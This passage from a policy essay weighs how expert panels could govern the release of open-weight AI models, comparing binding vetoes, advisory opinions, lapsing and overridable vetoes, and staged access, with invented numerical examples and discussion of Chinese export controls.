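In the Pfizer case, EU judges said that experts have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk to accept. This applies to releasing model weights too. Tse and colleagues strengthen the point by arguing that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on how well a society can withstand attacks, for example through cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, or acceptable in one country but not in its neighbour. Experts on AI models have no special knowledge of how strong a society's defences are.

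The developer's executives have no mandate either, and they have money at stake. A legislature could keep the political part of the decision by writing into law which harms count and how much evidence a developer must produce, leaving the panel to judge whether a particular model meets the standard. But the law would probably use a phrase like "unreasonable risk", and the panel would have to decide what that meant.

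After a disaster, the developer and the panel could also blame each other, the developer because the panel approved the model and the panel because the developer's tests missed the danger. Whoever altered the weights may be impossible to find. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly alter its abilities or risks, but this helps only if that person can be identified. Lawmakers could reduce this blame-shifting by stating that a panel's approval is no defence in court, which would still give the developer a reason to test carefully. The developer would object, with some justification, that it had to obey the panel's refusals and also be held liable for the panel's mistakes.

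Some opponents think a panel would refuse too many releases. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* calls the idea that open models are inherently dangerous misguided, and sees more risk in the harm government restrictions would do to "innovation and liberty". A panel's procedures can also block releases. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if it requires too large a majority or too many members present. If a developer needs the panel's permission, the panel's failure to decide has the same effect as a refusal.

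The obvious remedy is to review fewer models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and use simplified evaluation for models well below them. This would spare most developers, but it would not help the few whose models are near the threshold, who have the most to lose from a cautious panel.

Companies also have more to gain from capturing a binding panel than an advisory one. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can influence its own board by picking the first members, threatening the funding, withholding information or burying it in long documents. They recommend letting the board choose its later members, paying it indirectly and several years in advance, and protecting members from removal over the substance of their decisions. Those measures address influence from the company under review,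 but a government panel would also have to guard against that company's competitors, since a firm that sells access to closed models gains whenever the panel stops another developer from giving away a similar model.

Advisory panels can be captured too, and the harm may be harder to notice because a captured panel lends expert approval to a decision the company had already made. But other people can ignore its advice. Schuett and colleagues concede that a board with substantial powers needs oversight itself. They suggest that a central body might supervise many such boards, but leave open who would supervise that body.

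### Similar weights from abroad

Some figures support the objection that a foreign laboratory would soon publish a similar model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It also cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Hedlin argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, more dangerous Chinese models would spread in their place.

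An argument against a general ban does not necessarily apply to a panel that refuses only a few models. Such a panel would still gain some time, perhaps six months before a comparable foreign model arrived. The delay may be useful against hacking, where defenders could use it to repair software, and less useful against biological threats, where defences take years.

The objection also assumes that foreign developers can publish whatever they like, which became less true in October 2026. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of export controls. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the restricted items would include weights and source code for the largest or highest-ranked models, such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Officials cited the danger that criminals or hostile groups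 would use them against critical infrastructure. The consultation ran until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). But exporters had to register covered technologies at once, which no earlier revision of the list had required, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The controls may turn out to be mild. The ministry promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly. Officials rather than an expert panel make these decisions, and nobody outside China knows whether they would refuse a model for being dangerous, but Beijing now has a procedure for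 doing so. Hedlin thinks the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had leading open models to regulate, and a Chinese licensing office would give American negotiators a counterpart.

### A worked example

Some of these arguments turn on numbers that nobody seems to have measured. Invented ones can at least show which numbers matter.

Suppose developers propose 100 open-weight releases, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. A panel objects to 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones. It catches most of the dangerous models, but 9 of its 17 objections are false alarms.

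If the panel's veto is binding, developers release the 2 dangerous models it missed and keep 9 safe models private. If the panel only advises and developers override half of its objections at random, they release on average 4 of the 8 dangerous models it caught plus the 2 it missed, for a total of 6. Half of the 9 false alarms still stand, so an average of 4.5 safe models stay private.

If D is the harm from publishing one dangerous model and H is the harm from withholding one safe model, the veto causes a total harm of 2D + 9H and the random overrides cause 6D + 4.5H. The veto is better when 4D is greater than 4.5H, meaning that publishing a dangerous model does more than 1.125 times as much harm as withholding a safe one.

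Developers might do better than chance, since they know their models well. If they override 80% of the false alarms and only 20% of the true ones, they release 1.6 of the 8 dangerous models the panel flagged. Counting the 2 the panel missed, they release 3.6 dangerous models in total and keep only 1.8 safe models private. The total loss under the advisory system is now 3.6D + 1.8H. The veto is better when 1.6D is more than 7.2H, that is, when releasing a dangerous model does more than 4.5 times as much harm as withholding a safe one.

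| Arrangement | Dangerous models published | Safe models held back | The veto does better if D is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | 2 | 9 | |
| Advice, with half the objections overridden at random | 6 | 4.5 | 1.125 × H |
| Advice, with mostly false alarms overridden | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 × H |

The threshold is the number of safe models that overrides release for each dangerous one, so it depends mainly on which objections developers override, not how often they do so. Commercial pressure could make developers worse than chance at choosing which objections to override, because the most capable model is often the most valuable and the most dangerous. If they overrode 80% of the true alarms and half of the false ones, they would release 4.5 safe models and 6.4 dangerous ones, and the veto would be better even if releasing a dangerous model did only 0.71 times as much harm as wrongly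 holding a safe one.

The threshold also rises when dangerous models are rare. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous and the panel is as accurate as before, the veto does better than the well-informed developers only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 49.5 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a safe one. A model that enabled an attack killing thousands of people would easily meet that threshold, but one that made phishing emails slightly more convincing probably would not. This is a good reason to confine any veto to a short list of catastrophic harms.

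### Substitutes and second attempts

Suppose half of the dangerous models have an equally dangerous substitute that is already public. Releasing those models adds no harm, so the average harm from a dangerous release halves. Measured against a dangerous model with no substitute, the thresholds double to 2.25 and 9. If half of the safe models also have a substitute that people can use instead, the average loss from refusing a safe model halves too, and the thresholds return to 1.125 and 4.5. Public substitutes therefore weaken the case for a veto only when dangerous models have closer substitutes than safe ones do.

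*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A panel could have cleared each open model because the others were available as substitutes, and let the small added risks accumulate.

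Letting developers resubmit makes the veto work better if the second review is accurate. Suppose developers return with better evidence for all 17 refused models, and the panel then clears 6 of the 9 safe ones and none of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that each delay is a third as bad as a permanent refusal. The total loss under the veto is now 2D for the dangerous models, 3H for the safe ones that stay private and 2H for the delays, or 2D + 5H. Against the well-informed developers, the threshold falls from 4.5 to 2.

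If the second review also clears one dangerous model, the loss under the veto is 3D + 5H and the threshold rises to about 5.3, which is worse than allowing no second attempt. The panel should therefore ask for new tests or a changed model before reopening a case. Otherwise a developer can keep applying until the members get tired or the membership changes.

### Tiers and stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered access, in which a developer may open a model further as it provides more evidence of safety. Developers could release ordinary models freely. For a few advanced models with clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

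Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model's remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips out its safeguards, and its developer can publish the weights. The developer of a yellow model should restrict access or widen it in stages. A red model has crossed a line, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and its developer should suspend the release. The developer decides which zone a model belongs in, though a panel could do this instead.

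Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, offers its own release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing the model's potential for misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine it in controlled settings. It then opened wider access and an API, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account, and it does not indicate that the partners could have stopped the company from publishing the weights.

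The comparison with medical data understates the harm a leak of model weights can do. Leaked patient records cause serious harm, but mostly to those patients, whereas one verified researcher who leaks the weights has in effect published them. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for people who could never have removed them themselves, so even a single leak can reach ordinary users. Sandboxes avoid this problem but rule out some of the research that needs the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

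The Manhattan Institute's proposal would make a panel's approval binding too, obliging the company to publish its model. Hardly any other panel has that power. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The weakness is the schedule, because evaluators who needed another month would delay a release that customers had already planned around.

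### One release under five designs

In an invented case, a company wants to publish the weights of a coding model. Outside testers have fine-tuned the model, and it now finds flaws in common software about as well as a professional team. The testers removed its safeguards in an afternoon. A nine-member panel votes seven to two against publication. The two dissenters expect a similar foreign model within six months.

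**Advice with published reasons.** The panel publishes its opinion and reasons, and the company must reply in writing and wait 30 days before acting. The company can reply that defenders also need the model and that a foreign developer will release a similar one anyway, then publish the weights. It is responsible for the result whether or not it follows the advice. If it releases the model against the panel's advice and criminals use it, plaintiffs and legislators can cite the opinion against the company. That prospect may restrain a large company with a reputation and assets to protect, but a start-up that expects to run out of money in a year has much less to lose.

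Under a one-way veto, the weights stay private until the panel changes its mind. If the model was harmless, the panel's members are accountable for the mistake only to the extent that somebody can appeal, question them in public or decline to reappoint them. If they had approved a dangerous model, the company should still be responsible, since it chose to publish. The strength of the veto depends on its legal source. Schuett and colleagues point out that a panel created by contract cannot force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breaking the contract. A company that valued the release highly could publish and pay damages. To prevent this, the contract would need a very large penalty, and the panel would need time to reach a judge before the upload.

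**A veto that lapses unless renewed.** The refusal lasts 90 days, and the panel must then vote again and give fresh reasons to renew it. Software makers use the first period to fix the flaws that the model found. When the foreign model appears, the panel has little left to protect and lets its refusal lapse. This design deals well with over-caution because members have to defend an old refusal to keep it in force. But it also allows a release when the panel does nothing. Anyone who wanted the weights published could leave seats empty until the panel lacked a quorum, much as the health department left the Preventive Services Task Force unable to meet. Members who choose to let a refusal lapse share responsibility with the company. If they could not meet, whoever failed to appoint members is responsible, and the law should extend the refusal until a court or a full panel has reviewed the case.

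**A named official can publicly override the panel's veto.** The commerce secretary reads the panel's opinion and has two weeks to sign an order allowing publication, with reasons. The order takes effect only after a further delay, which gives opponents time to go to court. This is the only design that makes one identifiable person responsible both for harm if the weights are released and for the lost benefits if a harmless model stays private. However, lobbyists will also know whom to lobby, and the panel's members would need the kind of protection from dismissal that the patent judges kept.

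A company could build a private version of this design. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting its directors override the panel if their majority is proportionally at least as large as the panel's. After a seven-to-two panel vote, eight out of ten directors would have to vote to accept the risk.

**Binding control over staged access only.** The panel decides when the model moves from company staff to vetted testers and then to paying customers, while the model stays on the company's servers. For example, it keeps the coding model with testers for three months, finds that they can misuse it, and sends it back for changes. The panel is responsible for mistakes at these stages, and it can usually correct them within days. After the last stage, the company alone decides whether to publish the weights and is responsible for that decision. Each stage needs a time limit, or the panel could block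 publication forever by never approving the next stage.

Companies would probably accept this last design most readily, since it leaves them the most valuable decision, whether to publish the weights. But the panel's authority would end just before publication, an irreversible step of the kind reserved for federal agencies in American biology. Staged control would work better combined with a veto over releasing the weights. The veto would apply only to models that could contribute to catastrophic harm, and a named official could override it. The panel would then have months of evidence from the earlier stages when it made that decision, and the two dissenters could take their case to a secretary.
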